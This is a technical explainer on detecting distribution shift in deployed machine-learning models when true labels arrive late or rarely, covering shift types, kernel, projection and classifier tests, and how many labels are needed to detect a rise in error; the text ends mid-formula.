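# Detecting distribution shift in deployed models when labels are late or scarce

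## What a monitor of a deployed model can observe

Machine learning models learn from past cases. Before launch, their builders measure a model's error rate on other past cases, and that rate holds for later cases only as long as they resemble the earlier ones. Changes that make later cases differ are called distribution shift, dataset shift or drift. For example, a lender's scoring model can become less accurate in a recession, and a hospital's model in an epidemic, even though the code hasn't changed.

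The direct way to monitor a deployed model is to compare its predictions with the true labels. This works well when labels arrive promptly for every case, but in many applications they don't. A borrower may default two years after the loan, and a radiologist may have time to re-read only one scan in fifty. Much of the research on monitoring is therefore about substitutes for the missing labels, each of which relies on an assumption about how the data have changed.

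X is the model's input, such as a loan application or a scan, and Y is the true outcome for that input, called the label. The model's prediction, f(X), is a guess at Y and never counts as a label, even when the model is confident. The operator, meaning whoever runs the model, compares later data with reference data, which are labelled cases from a period when the model demonstrably worked.

### The joint distribution and how it can change

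The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every combination of input and label. For a lender, it says how often an applicant with a given income, job and credit history turns up and then defaults. One can split it in two equivalent ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

P(X, Y) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

The first line multiplies the probability of each input by the probability of each label given that input. The second multiplies the probability of each label by the probability of each input given that label. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) explains that the first form suits problems in which the inputs cause the outcome, and the second suits problems in which the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. Shifts are usually named according to which factor changes and which stays the same.

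In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then given only cartoons. The inputs look different, but the correct label for any given image stays the same.

In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. For example, more patients have flu during flu season, but flu causes the same symptoms as before.

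Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X), so the same input now goes with a different outcome. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of soft drinks in the United States, where the same drink has a different name depending on where the speaker lives. Diagnostic criteria for mental illness also change over time. Moving the cut-off above which a blood measurement counts as positive would cause a sudden concept shift.

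These categories can overlap, because label shift usually changes P(Y | X) as well. Suppose that 80% of people with flu have a fever, and 10% of people without flu do. If 5% of a clinic's patients have flu, a patient with a fever has about a 30% chance of having it. If 20% of the patients have flu, that chance is about 67%. P(Y | X) has more than doubled for the same fever, although only the frequency of flu has changed. González and colleagues distinguish label shift from concept shift by using the second term only when P(X | Y) changes too. A looser usage applies it to any change in P(Y | X).

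Covariate shift and label shift can also coincide. If the input fully determines the label, a change in class frequencies leaves both P(X | Y) and P(Y | X) unchanged, so it meets both definitions. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), a paper on estimating class frequencies in unlabelled data, concludes that under its assumptions the data alone cannot distinguish the two kinds of shift. Choosing between them then requires knowledge of the problem.

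Real changes can violate both the covariate shift and label shift assumptions. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) give the example of an epidemic, which changes how many people are ill, while mutations and partly effective vaccines change the symptoms of those who are.

A monitor without labels cannot detect "pure" concept shift, in which P(Y | X) changes while P(X) stays the same. Dive into Deep Learning describes an extreme version in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped for every image, while the distribution of images stays the same.

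### Tests, false alarms and power

A two-sample test checks whether two batches of data could have come from the same distribution. In monitoring, one batch is the reference data and the other is a window of recent cases. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) describes the common procedure. The operator picks the recent window, reduces each case in both batches to a summary, computes a test statistic that measures how far the two sets of summaries differ, and raises an alarm if the statistic exceeds a threshold.

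The summary determines which changes the test can detect. If the summary keeps the input and the label together, the procedure is a joint-distribution test, and in principle any change in P(X, Y) can trigger it. If the summary records only whether the model was wrong, the test responds only to changes in the error rate. Both tests need labels. A summary computed from the input alone, such as the model's prediction, needs no labels, but it cannot detect pure concept shift, in which P(Y | X) changes while P(X) stays the same.

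Two batches from the same distribution will still differ a little by chance. Eight of one month's 100 applicants might default, and thirteen of the next month's 100, even if the same kind of people apply. The threshold for raising an alarm has to allow for this variation. The false-alarm rate, or type I error rate, is the probability that the test raises an alarm when nothing it tests for has changed. It is often set at 5%. Power is the probability that the test raises an alarm when a change of a given size has occurred.

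A test's power depends on the size of the change it is meant to detect. A test can have excellent power against a doubling of the error rate and almost none against a rise of one percentage point, so a claim that a monitor "has 90% power" means little unless it specifies the change. Power also determines how much can be concluded when a test raises no alarm. If the test had a 90% chance of catching a five-point rise, the absence of an alarm is fair evidence against such a rise, but it is very weak evidence if the chance was only 15%.

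For a given test and amount of data, raising the threshold reduces both false alarms and power. To improve one without worsening the other, the operator needs more data or a better test statistic.

Unlike a one-off experiment, monitoring involves repeated testing, so false alarms accumulate. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run on fresh data every day, produces about 18 false alarms a year when nothing is wrong. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore require the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm to stay below a chosen level, however often the operator checks. Tests and bounds with this guarantee are called anytime-valid.

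### Why a detected shift need not be harmful

An alarm from a sound test is evidence that the data have changed, but in practice they nearly always have. *Failing Loudly* (2018), an empirical comparison of shift detectors, notes that distributions shift constantly and often benignly. Cobb and Van Looveren give the example of a model that classifies photographs of animals. Its reference data include day and night pictures, so any batch from a single night differs from them, and a strict test of equality would raise an alarm every night. Their skin-lesion classifier has a similar problem because patients of different ages tend to come at different times of day, even though the model was trained on all ages and performs well on them.

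What the operator usually cares about is risk, the model's expected loss. With a loss of 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, risk is simply the error rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas turn this into a test by fixing a tolerance in advance. Writing R for the risk, they raise an alarm only when the data support

R(later data) > R(reference data) + tolerance

A shift that satisfies this inequality is harmful. Every other shift, however large or obvious, is benign.

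One of their simulations shows how large a benign shift can be. Two classes form round clouds of points with a standard deviation of one, centred two units to either side of a dividing line. The share of the right-hand class then drops from 70% to 30%. Any reasonable test of the inputs or the labels would detect this change. But a model that splits the points along the dividing line gets about 2.3% of each cloud wrong, so its overall error rate stays the same. Whether the shift is benign does depend on the loss. As in the flu example, the probability of each class given the input has changed, and an operator who relies on the model's stated probabilities, not just its yes-or-no predictions, could have good reason to call the same shift harmful.

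So "false alarm" has no fixed meaning across the literature. An alarm about the animals at night is correct if the test is for a change in the distribution, but false if the test is for whether the model got worse. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of shift detection for models that work on tables of data, uses the second meaning. It labels a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 percentage points and counts alarms on other shifts as unnecessary. This threshold comes from applying Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on how far an average can stray by chance, to 1,280 cases, so it reflects what a sample of that size can establish. A business that loses money when accuracy drops by two points would need a lower threshold, and more data to support it.

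The decision to retrain or withdraw a model should depend on whether the shift is harmful or benign. This is hard to determine when labels are late or scarce, because the loss on a case depends on its label, Y. Without labels, as *Failing Loudly* observes, one cannot compute the error on new data directly.

### Four ways in which labels fail

Labels may arrive late. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the interval between a decision and its label the "blind period" and reports that cardholders report fraudulent charges days or weeks after the transaction, while clinical outcomes can take months or years to emerge. A companion preprint, *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), puts the delay at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for credit scoring, where a loan has to run its course before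 it can be labeled good. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) gives a delay of weeks, months or longer for a model that predicts whether a patient will eventually seek mental-health treatment. Late labels can be complete and accurate, but they describe cases from some time ago.

In other settings, labels are sparse because people must be paid to produce them, for example by reading a scan or judging a chatbot's answer. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) starts from this situation. The labelling rate, which is the share of deployed predictions that ever receive a true label, may be a few per cent or less. If the operator picks the cases to label at random, they resemble the unlabelled cases, so having few labels makes estimates noisier but does not bias them.

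Selectively missing labels skew estimates of a model's performance. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working with a microlending company that wanted to compare a model with its human loan officers. When an officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the company could check the repayment record to see which decision was right. But it had no record to check when the officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

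*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) measures the size of sampling bias in micro-loans in Spain, which is rarely possible. Of the 39,579 applicants the lender accepted in the ordinary way, 39% were delinquent for at least three consecutive months. The lender had also approved 1,967 applicants at random, including people it would normally have rejected, and 66% of them were delinquent for that long. An estimate for all applicants based on the ordinary loans would therefore be 27 percentage points too low, and another 40,000 ordinary loans would not correct it.

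How well a lender can correct for missing labels depends on why they are missing. If the lender based its decisions only on information in X, applicants with known outcomes can in principle stand in for similar applicants without them, provided that the lender accepted some people of each kind. If staff also used information outside X, accepted and rejected applicants may differ in ways that X does not capture. For example, Kozodoi and colleagues mention applicants whom staff reject because of a court judgment for debt, despite a good score from a model that has no access to the judgment. It is hard to tell from the lender's data alone which situation holds.

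Finally, labels may be absent. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes that models which predict events far in the future may have no labels while they are in use. In other cases, nobody pays for labels. Cobb and Van Looveren consider missing labels typical at the time a detector has to decide, and they point out that if labels were available for the skin-lesion model, nobody would need to predict them.

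The four failures can occur together. Loan labels are both late and selectively missing. A hospital that audits a small random sample of cases may wait months for each result.

### A running example

Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 10% on reference data and makes 1,000 predictions a day in deployment. Each day the operator picks 20 of them at random for labelling, and each label arrives 60 days after the prediction. One day the error rate rises to 15% and stays there.

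The model now makes about 150 mistakes a day instead of 100. Among the 20 cases picked for labelling, the average number of mistakes rises from two to three. The operator has all 1,000 inputs and predictions the same day, but they may or may not look unusual, since the rise in error could come from any of the shifts described above. Because the cases are picked at random, the labels are not selective, but they are still scarce and late. How soon can anyone know that the model has got worse?

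## How joint-distribution tests work and what they detect

The null hypothesis of a joint-distribution test is that P(X, Y) is the same in the reference data and the later data. Tests measure the distance between the two samples in different ways, and some are better than others at detecting a change in the relation between X and Y.

As an extreme example, suppose half of a lender's applicants are salaried and half are self-employed. In the reference data, every salaried applicant repays and every self-employed applicant defaults. Later the pattern reverses. Half the applicants are still salaried and half the loans still end in default, so comparing the inputs alone or the labels alone shows no change. This is pure concept shift, in which only the relationship between inputs and labels changes, and a test can detect it only by comparing the two together.

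### Kernel tests

A kernel is a function k that measures how similar two cases are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2σ²)

which equals 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ determines how quickly it falls. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average similarity within each sample with the average similarity across the two. For m reference cases z and n later cases z′, the usual estimate is

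MMD² = 1/(m(m−1)) · Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ) + 1/(n(n−1)) · Σ k(z′ᵢ, z′ⱼ) − 2/(mn) · Σ k(zᵢ, z′ⱼ)

where the first two sums leave out the comparison of a case with itself. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses this formula to monitor inputs. In a joint-distribution test, z is the pair (x, y).

In the lending example, let k be 1 if two applicants match in both job type and outcome, and 0 otherwise. Two random reference cases match half the time, and so do two random later cases, but a reference case never matches a later one. MMD² is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 − 2 × 0 = 1. If k compared only job types, a reference case would also match a later one half the time, and MMD² would be 1/2 + 1/2 − 2 × 1/2 = 0.

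Solera and Palazzi (2016), in *A Statistical Test for Joint Distributions Equivalence*, build the joint version by multiplying a kernel for inputs by a kernel for labels, so two cases count as similar only if both their inputs and their labels are similar. Stacking the input and label into one vector and applying a Gaussian kernel also gives a product of two kernels, because the exponential of a sum is a product, but it forces both to use the same bandwidth. If the input is an image with thousands of pixels, a bandwidth wide enough for the pixels means that a difference in the label has almost no effect on the similarity. Using separate kernels avoids this problem because each can have its own bandwidth.

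The Gaussian kernel is "characteristic", which means that the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The test will therefore detect any change in P(X, Y) given enough data, and the amount needed depends on the change.

The test also needs a threshold. Solera and Palazzi derive one mathematically, but their proof treats X and Y as independent, which they concede is rarely the case. A permutation test is safer. The operator pools the two samples, shuffles the tags that record which sample each case came from, and recomputes the statistic, always keeping each input with its own label. If nothing has changed, the tags are arbitrary, and the original statistic should look like any of the shuffled ones. After B shuffles the p-value is

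p = (1 + number of shuffled statistics at least as large as the original) / (B + 1)

With 99 shuffles and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test raises an alarm if at most four shuffled statistics are at least as large as the original. This false-alarm rate holds for small samples and for any statistic, provided that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information under the null hypothesis. Ten scans of one patient violate this assumption because they resemble each other more than scans of ten different patients would.

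The exact MMD compares every case with every other, so doubling the data quadruples the computation. Random Fourier features make the test practical on large tables by turning each case into a list of a few hundred random wave-like features. The squared distance between the two samples' average lists approximates MMD², and the computation grows only in proportion to the number of cases. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) uses this method on data from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer, and its experiments appear at the end of this section.

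### Projection tests

A projection test reduces each pair (x, y) to a randomly weighted sum of its coordinates, then compares the two samples on that sum. In the lending example, suppose "salaried" and "repaid" are coded as +1, and "self-employed" and "defaulted" as −1. Then x + y is +2 or −2 for every reference case and 0 for every later case, so the sum reveals a change that neither column shows by itself.

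Pullu and colleagues try two versions. Projected KS takes 32 random projections and computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic for each, which is the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions. Because each comparison could produce a false alarm, the test applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by 32, and raises an alarm if any projection passes that stricter threshold. The sliced Wasserstein distance measures how far the points of one sample would have to move to match the other along each projection, and averages this over the projections.

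Random projections detect shift less well in high dimensions. If the shift affects only a few of many coordinates, most random directions are nearly perpendicular to it, so the two projected samples look almost the same.

One can also run the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each column separately, including the label. This approach never compares two columns at once, so it would detect no shift in the lending example. It is easy to mistake for a joint-distribution test because it uses both inputs and labels.

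### Classifier tests and DetectShift

Another approach is to train a separate classifier to tell reference cases from later ones, using x and y together as features. If the two distributions are identical, no classifier can reliably beat chance on held-out cases, so reliably beating chance is evidence of a shift.

The power of this test depends on the classifier. In the lending example, a logistic regression on x and y with no interaction term would assign every case a probability of one half, because neither variable is informative alone. A small decision tree would separate the samples perfectly.

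Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, use the classifier's probabilities to find out which part of the distribution has moved. Their method, DetectShift, first converts the probabilities into a density ratio, which says how much more common a pair is in the later data than in the reference data:

p_later(x, y) / p_ref(x, y) = (n_ref / n_later) · P(later | x, y) / P(reference | x, y)

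Here n_ref and n_later are the numbers of reference and later cases used to train the classifier. The average logarithm of this ratio over held-out later cases estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(X, Y). The true divergence is zero if the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Repeating the procedure with x alone estimates KL(X), and repeating it with y alone estimates KL(Y).

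The divergence splits in the same two ways as the joint distribution:

KL(X, Y) = KL(X) + KL(Y | X)

KL(X, Y) = KL(Y) + KL(X | Y)

KL(Y | X) is the divergence between the old and new label distributions for a given input, averaged over later inputs. KL(X, Y) is the sum of KL(X) and KL(Y | X), because the joint density is a product and the logarithm of a product is a sum. DetectShift can therefore estimate KL(Y | X) by subtracting its estimate of KL(X) from its estimate of KL(X, Y), and it can estimate KL(X | Y) in a similar way. Errors in either estimate carry over into the difference, which can be negative although the true value never is.

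In the flu example from the previous section, the share of patients with flu rises from 5% to 20%. With fever as the only input and natural logarithms, KL(X, Y) is 0.140. The first split gives 0.040 for X and 0.100 for Y given X, while the second gives 0.140 for Y and zero for X given Y. An operator who computed only the first split might conclude that most of the change was concept shift, but the second shows that only the frequency of flu has changed.

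Maia Polo and colleagues test each of the five quantities for a statistically significant change. They use the ordinary permutation test for P(X), P(Y) and the joint distribution. For P(X | Y), they shuffle tags only among cases with the same label, so a change in class frequencies doesn't trigger an alarm. With discrete labels, these four tests keep the false-alarm rate at or below its nominal level.

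P(Y | X) is harder to test because few cases share exactly the same input. DetectShift uses a conditional randomisation test. It estimates the distribution of Y given X from labelled data, draws artificial labels from the estimate, and checks whether the real labels give a larger statistic than the artificial ones. The false-alarm rate can exceed the nominal 5% by up to the distance between the estimated and true distributions of all the test labels taken together. Small errors on individual cases can add up, so this bound may offer little protection when the test set is large.

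In simulations, DetectShift had about as much power as specialised tests to detect changes in P(X) or P(Y), and more power to detect changes in P(X | Y) or P(Y | X). In the P(Y | X) comparison, however, Maia Polo and colleagues gave the tests the correct null distribution, so the result doesn't show how the method performs when that distribution has to be estimated and the estimate is poor.

They also created label shift in two image datasets and one dataset of product reviews by changing only the class frequencies. Unless the shift was very small, DetectShift correctly found changes in everything except P(X | Y).

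Maia Polo and colleagues' most realistic application uses credit records of a million Brazilians from August 2019 to May 2020, with 20,000 sampled from each month. The label records whether a person fell 30 days behind on a debt in the following three months. P(X), P(X | Y) and the joint distribution drifted further from the reference over time. From February 2020, when the labels began to cover the pandemic, a larger share of the total drift came from P(Y) and P(Y | X). They speculate that longer repayment periods and lower interest rates caused this.

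When labels are scarce, one suggested shortcut is to train a classifier on plentiful unlabelled inputs to tell old from new, then use its output, h(x), in place of the full input in the joint test. This keeps false alarms under control but seriously weakens the test's ability to detect concept shift. If P(X) hasn't changed, an accurate h(x) is the same for every case and carries no information about the input. The joint test then only compares label frequencies, so it would miss the reversal in the lending example.

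### Testing only the relation between input and label

A joint-distribution test can raise an alarm for any change, including covariate shift. An operator who wants to know whether the same input still leads to the same outcome needs a test of P(Y | X) that tolerates changes in P(X).

A test of whether P(Y | X) differs between two samples needs assumptions to be reliable. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) proves that if X is continuous, a test that controls false alarms for every possible pair of distributions has no power against any alternative. Intuitively, two cases almost never have exactly the same input, so a test has to compare cases with similar inputs. Those comparisons are informative only if P(Y | X) varies smoothly with X or obeys some other restriction. The inputs in the two samples must also overlap. If the new data contain cartoons and the reference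 data contain only photographs, there are no reference labels for cartoons to compare with the new ones.

Hu and Lei (2020), in *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction*, rely on good estimates of density ratios. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Split both samples in two. Use one part of each to train classifiers that estimate V(x, y), the ratio of the reference density of y given x to the later one, and g(x), the ratio of the later density of x to the reference one.
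2. Take K later cases from the remaining data and match each with its own batch of m reference cases.
3. Rank the later case's V among those in its batch, weighting each case by g so that a change in P(X) doesn't distort the rank. Express the rank as a number U between 0 and 1.
4. Compute T = √(12K) · (1/2 − average U), and raise an alarm if T exceeds 1.645, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate.

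If P(Y | X) is unchanged and g is correct, U is uniform between 0 and 1, so its average is about one half. If P(Y | X) has changed, later cases tend to have a low V because their labels fit the old relation badly, which lowers the average of U. The factor of 12 appears because a uniform variable between 0 and 1 has variance 1/12.

The false alarm rate depends heavily on the choice of classifier. In Hu and Lei's low-dimensional simulations, it stayed near 5% when the estimate of g was good, but a random forest estimated g so badly that the test failed to control false alarms in every model they tried. They recommend checking the classifier's error on held-out data. A high error is a reason to treat an alarm with caution.

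Yan and Zhang (2022), in *A Nonparametric Two-sample Conditional Distribution Test*, object that this procedure needs large samples and loses power by splitting the data. They instead compare labels directly among cases with similar inputs. To set the threshold, they repeatedly give each case a new label drawn from cases with similar inputs in the pooled data and recompute the statistic.

This approach avoids density-ratio estimates but assumes that the densities are smooth. The number of operations grows with the fourth power of the total number of cases, compared with the square for an unconditional test based on the same kind of distance, so 1,000 cases take on the order of a trillion operations rather than a million. Smoothing over similar inputs also introduces a bias, which Yan and Zhang show is not negligible if the input has four or more dimensions. Their method suits small tables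 better than images or text.

Some tests can also show where the relation between inputs and labels changed. *Kernel conditional tests from learning-theoretic bounds* (2025) derives tests that identify the inputs at which two conditional distributions differ, with guarantees for finite samples. This would help a lender whose model has failed only for self-employed applicants. These guarantees also require assumptions, in this case about how well a learning algorithm can estimate the relation.

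### Why predictions cannot replace labels

A joint-distribution test on (X, f(X)) tests only the inputs. It uses the model's predictions, which are available immediately for every case, in place of missing labels.

For a fixed model f, the prediction is a function of the input. The probability that the pair (X, f(X)) falls in some set A is the probability that X is one of the inputs x for which (x, f(x)) is in A. This depends only on P(X), so if P(X) stays the same, the distribution of the pair does too. In terms of the identity above,

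KL(X, f(X)) = KL(X) + KL(f(X) | X) = KL(X) + 0

The same is true of a model that gives random answers, such as a language model that samples its words, as long as its probabilities for each input stay the same. If the lender's model learned that salaried applicants repay, it still predicts this after the reversal, and the pairs (x, f(x)) look as they did before. A test on those pairs will flag the change no more often than it raises a false alarm when nothing has changed, however many predictions it uses.

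Pullu and colleagues advise operators to add an outcome or a prediction to the tested data whenever either exists, saying this strengthens detection. This is right for true outcomes, but a prediction can help only as another summary of the input, for instance by giving more weight to the features that matter to the model. The relation between recorded inputs and predictions can also change if someone updates the model, or if the model uses an input that the monitor doesn't record. Both changes are useful to detect, but neither is evidence about P(Y | X).

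### The Trendyol experiments

Pullu and colleagues first tried their tests on 20 artificial data streams from five families. In each stream, P(X) stays constant and P(Y | X) changes at three points. Each test compared the first half of a stream with the second. The kernel and projection tests detected the change in every stream. Tests that compare one input feature at a time detected no changes in four of the families. They succeeded on the fifth, Random Tree, only because the stream generator had rescaled a column by mistake.

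Perfect recall does not prove that the tests detected a change in the relation between X and Y. The tested data included the label, and a change in P(Y | X) can also change the share of each class. Pullu and colleagues acknowledge that class shares may explain some of the success, but they did not compare results using inputs alone, labels alone and shuffled labels, which would settle the question.

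The per-column KS test detected the change in two further families, SEA and STAGGER, where the inputs had not changed, so it was probably responding to the class shares. It detected nothing in the remaining two, SINE and MIXED, but the kernel and projection tests did. This is better evidence that those tests responded to the pairing of inputs and labels, although the per-column test may have missed a modest change in class shares because of the Bonferroni correction.

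Recall also doesn't measure false alarms, so a test that always raised an alarm would score 100%. A second experiment moved a window of 5,000 cases along each stream. The p-values of the exact kernel test dropped around every change in SEA, MIXED and Random Tree and stayed high in between. Projected KS had only partial success, in two families.

The larger experiment used a table of about 137.5 million rows that feeds Trendyol's recommendation system. The table had no usable outcomes because 148 of its 158 numeric columns, including those for clicks and cart additions, contained only zeros. Pullu and colleagues therefore generated a label for every row. The original rule labels a row positive if a collection of products has any visual similarity to the item it is based on, which is true of 22% of rows. An alternative rule uses text similarity and labels 45% of rows positive. The two rules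 give different labels for 57% of rows.

They divided the table into 50 consecutive positions of about 2.75 million rows each. From 60% of the way through, they moved some labels towards the second rule and left the inputs unchanged. Once the shift is complete, about 26% of labels flip in the strong version and about 1.4% in the weak version. Averaged over the whole table, including the unshifted part, 5.2 to 10.3% of labels flip in the strong version and 0.29 to 0.57% in the weak version. The shift came suddenly, in an S-shaped ramp ("gradual"), in a straight ramp ("incremental"), or in alternating blocks ("recurring").

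The kernel test with random features and the sliced Wasserstein test compared each position with 100,000 reference rows. Their results in the strong version were:

| Type of shift | Kernel test: shifted positions detected | Kernel test: false alarms | Sliced Wasserstein: shifted positions detected | Sliced Wasserstein: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 95.2% | 3.4% | 95.2% | 10.3% |
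| Gradual | 71.4% | 3.4% | 76.2% | 6.9% |
| Incremental | 71.4% | 3.4% | 76.2% | 10.3% |
| Recurring | 83.3% | 2.6% | 83.3% | 13.2% |

On average, the kernel test detected 80.4% of shifted positions, with 3.2% false alarms. These percentages are imprecise because Pullu and colleagues ran each scenario only once, with at most 21 shifted positions per scenario. For example, the 95.2% detection rate for a sudden shift represents 20 of 21 positions, with a 95% confidence interval from 77% to 99%.

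The strong shift, once complete, also raises the share of positive labels from 22% to about 32%. With millions of rows, simply counting positives would reveal a change of that size, so the result is only weak evidence that the kernel test can detect a change in the pairing alone.

In the weak version, the kernel test detected no shifted positions. The sliced Wasserstein test raised an alarm at 9.5 to 16.7% of them, but also at 7.9 to 10.3% of unshifted positions. The threshold may partly explain this failure. Pullu and colleagues set it from 29 positions before the shift, and one unusual position, whose statistic was about 20 times the average, largely determined its value. Collections at that position were 19% larger than in the reference data and less similar to their source items. The alarm there counts as false because nobody had altered the labels, although the data did differ. Pullu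 and colleagues have not yet recalculated the threshold without that position, and they describe the weak result as a failure of this configuration, not a fundamental limit.

The other three tests were useless on this table because they raised alarms at 98 to 100% of unshifted positions. Per-column KS responded mainly to two columns of identification numbers, one with about 5.9 million distinct values. The reference sample was the first 10,000 rows of its table and each later sample was the first 20,000 rows of its position, so the identification numbers differed whether or not the labels had shifted. Sampling randomly from both periods or leaving out these columns might have prevented this, but Pullu and colleagues have tested neither. The exact kernel test also failed, even though the same code had closely reproduced published results on the image benchmark of *Failing Loudly*. The researchers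 suspect that its small subsamples and varying bandwidth caused the failure.

All these experiments had a label for every row, so they show how small a shift the tests can detect when labels are plentiful, but not what happens when labels are scarce. At 20 labels a day, the operator in the running example would need about 376 years to label as many cases as a single Trendyol position contains.

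## Why the power of these tests falls with the number of labels

A joint-distribution test compares pairs (x, y), so it cannot use an input without a label. In the running example, only 20 of each day's 1,000 inputs are labelled, so the test gains 20 pairs a day. Collecting more unlabelled inputs would not increase that number.

Tests have less power when there are fewer labels, so a monitor with too few labels raises no alarm most of the time, whether or not the model has got worse. Having few labels doesn't cause extra false alarms, because a permutation test controls their rate even in small samples.

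When a test on 20 labels raises no alarm, that is almost no evidence that the joint distribution is unchanged, as the figures below show. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), a position paper, treats an unchanged joint distribution as an indication that the model's performance has not degraded, so it is easy to misread the lack of an alarm as a sign that the model still performs well.

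### What an unlabelled input contributes

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed data if a particular change has happened, divided by their probability if nothing has changed. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same false-alarm rate has more power than one that raises an alarm when this ratio is high. Each labelled case multiplies the ratio by

p_later(x, y) / p_ref(x, y)

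and each unlabelled input multiplies it by

p_later(x) / p_ref(x)

Under pure concept shift, P(X) stays the same, so each unlabelled input multiplies the likelihood ratio by exactly 1, and even a million of them leave it unchanged.

In practice the operator doesn't know the two distributions in full, and unlabelled inputs can then make an estimate less noisy. Lee, Shekhar and Kim (2026), in *A Semi-Supervised Kernel Two-Sample Test*, note that standard two-sample tests ignore this information and build a test that uses it. Suppose there are n labelled cases and m unlabelled ones from the same period. In the idealised version of their method, applied to the model's loss L, the variance of the estimated average loss is

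E[Var(L | X)] / n + Var(E[L | X]) / (n + m)

Unlabelled inputs shrink only the term on the right, which reflects how much the expected loss differs from one input to another. The term on the left shrinks only with more labels, because it reflects how unpredictable the loss is for a given input. If every input has the same 10% chance of a wrong prediction, the right-hand term is already zero, so unlabelled inputs do not help.

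### How many labels it takes to detect a rise in the error rate

The simplest case shows how quickly the requirement grows. The operator knows from the reference data that the error rate was p₀ = 10%, labels n recent cases and computes the share of them that the model got wrong. If nothing has changed, this share is approximately normal, with mean p₀ and standard deviation √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n). For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the operator raises an alarm when the share exceeds

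p₀ + 1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

If the error rate has risen to p₁, the share has mean p₁ and standard deviation √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n). To have 80% power, the threshold must lie 0.842 of these standard deviations below p₁. Setting the two expressions for the threshold equal and solving for n gives

n = [ (1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% requires (0.494 + 0.301)² / 0.05², or about 253 labels. At 20 labels a day, the operator needs 13 days of labelling.

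Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% takes about 1,470 labels, or 74 days of labelling. This rise is two and a half times smaller but needs nearly six times as many labels, because the formula squares the size of the rise.

The table below gives approximate power calculated from the binomial distribution, which is more accurate than the normal approximation for small samples. The threshold in each row is the lowest number of mistakes that keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

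| Labels | Days of labelling | Mistakes needed for an alarm | Power if the error rate is 15% | Power if it is 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 5 | 17% | 8% |
| 100 | 5 | 16 | 43% | 14% |
| 253 | 13 | 34 | 78% | 27% |
| 500 | 25 | 62 | 96% | 41% |

A single day's labels would miss the rise to 15% five times out of six. If the operator labelled all 1,000 predictions, one day would be enough to detect it more than 99% of the time. The number of days is

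n / (labelling rate × predictions per day)

so halving the labelling rate doubles the wait. These figures are for one test on a sample whose size the operator fixed in advance, and checking the count every day would require more labels. They also assume that the labelled cases are independent.

Suppose there are two classes, and the error rate has risen from 10% to 15% for every kind of input. The likelihood ratio then depends only on the number of mistakes, so counting mistakes is the most powerful test, and no other test could detect the change as reliably with fewer labels. A joint-distribution test can match it at best, and usually needs more labels.

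### Why a large reference set helps only a little

Operators often have far more reference data than recent labels. The extra reference data make the old error rate more certain, but they do nothing about the uncertainty in the new one. When both rates are estimates, the variance of the difference between them is approximately

p₀(1 − p₀)/n_ref + p₁(1 − p₁)/n

As n_ref grows, the part on the left disappears and the part on the right stays.

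If the reference sample is the same size as the recent one, detecting the rise to 15% takes about 540 labels in each. The recent sample needs about 282 labels if the reference sample is ten times as large, about 256 if it is a hundred times as large, and 253 even with unlimited reference data. Increasing the reference sample from 2,820 cases to 25,600 therefore saves 26 recent labels, or a little over a day of labelling.

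*PTED* (Stone, 2026), which describes software for comparing samples by the distances between cases, works out the extreme situation in which one sample contains a single case. The permutation test then amounts to ranking that case by its total distance from the others. With 128 cases in the other sample, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/129. Enlarging that sample lowers this limit, but the test still depends on a single rank, so its power against a given change stays bounded however large the sample is.

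### The price of testing for everything

Counting mistakes assumes that the change will raise the overall error rate. A joint-distribution test needs more labels because it does not make this assumption.

Suppose the inputs fall into ten equally common types, or cells, and the model was wrong 10% of the time in each. Instead of testing the overall error rate, the operator could test for a change in any of the cells. For a cell with nⱼ labels and eⱼ mistakes, compute

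(eⱼ − 0.1 · nⱼ)² / (0.09 · nⱼ)

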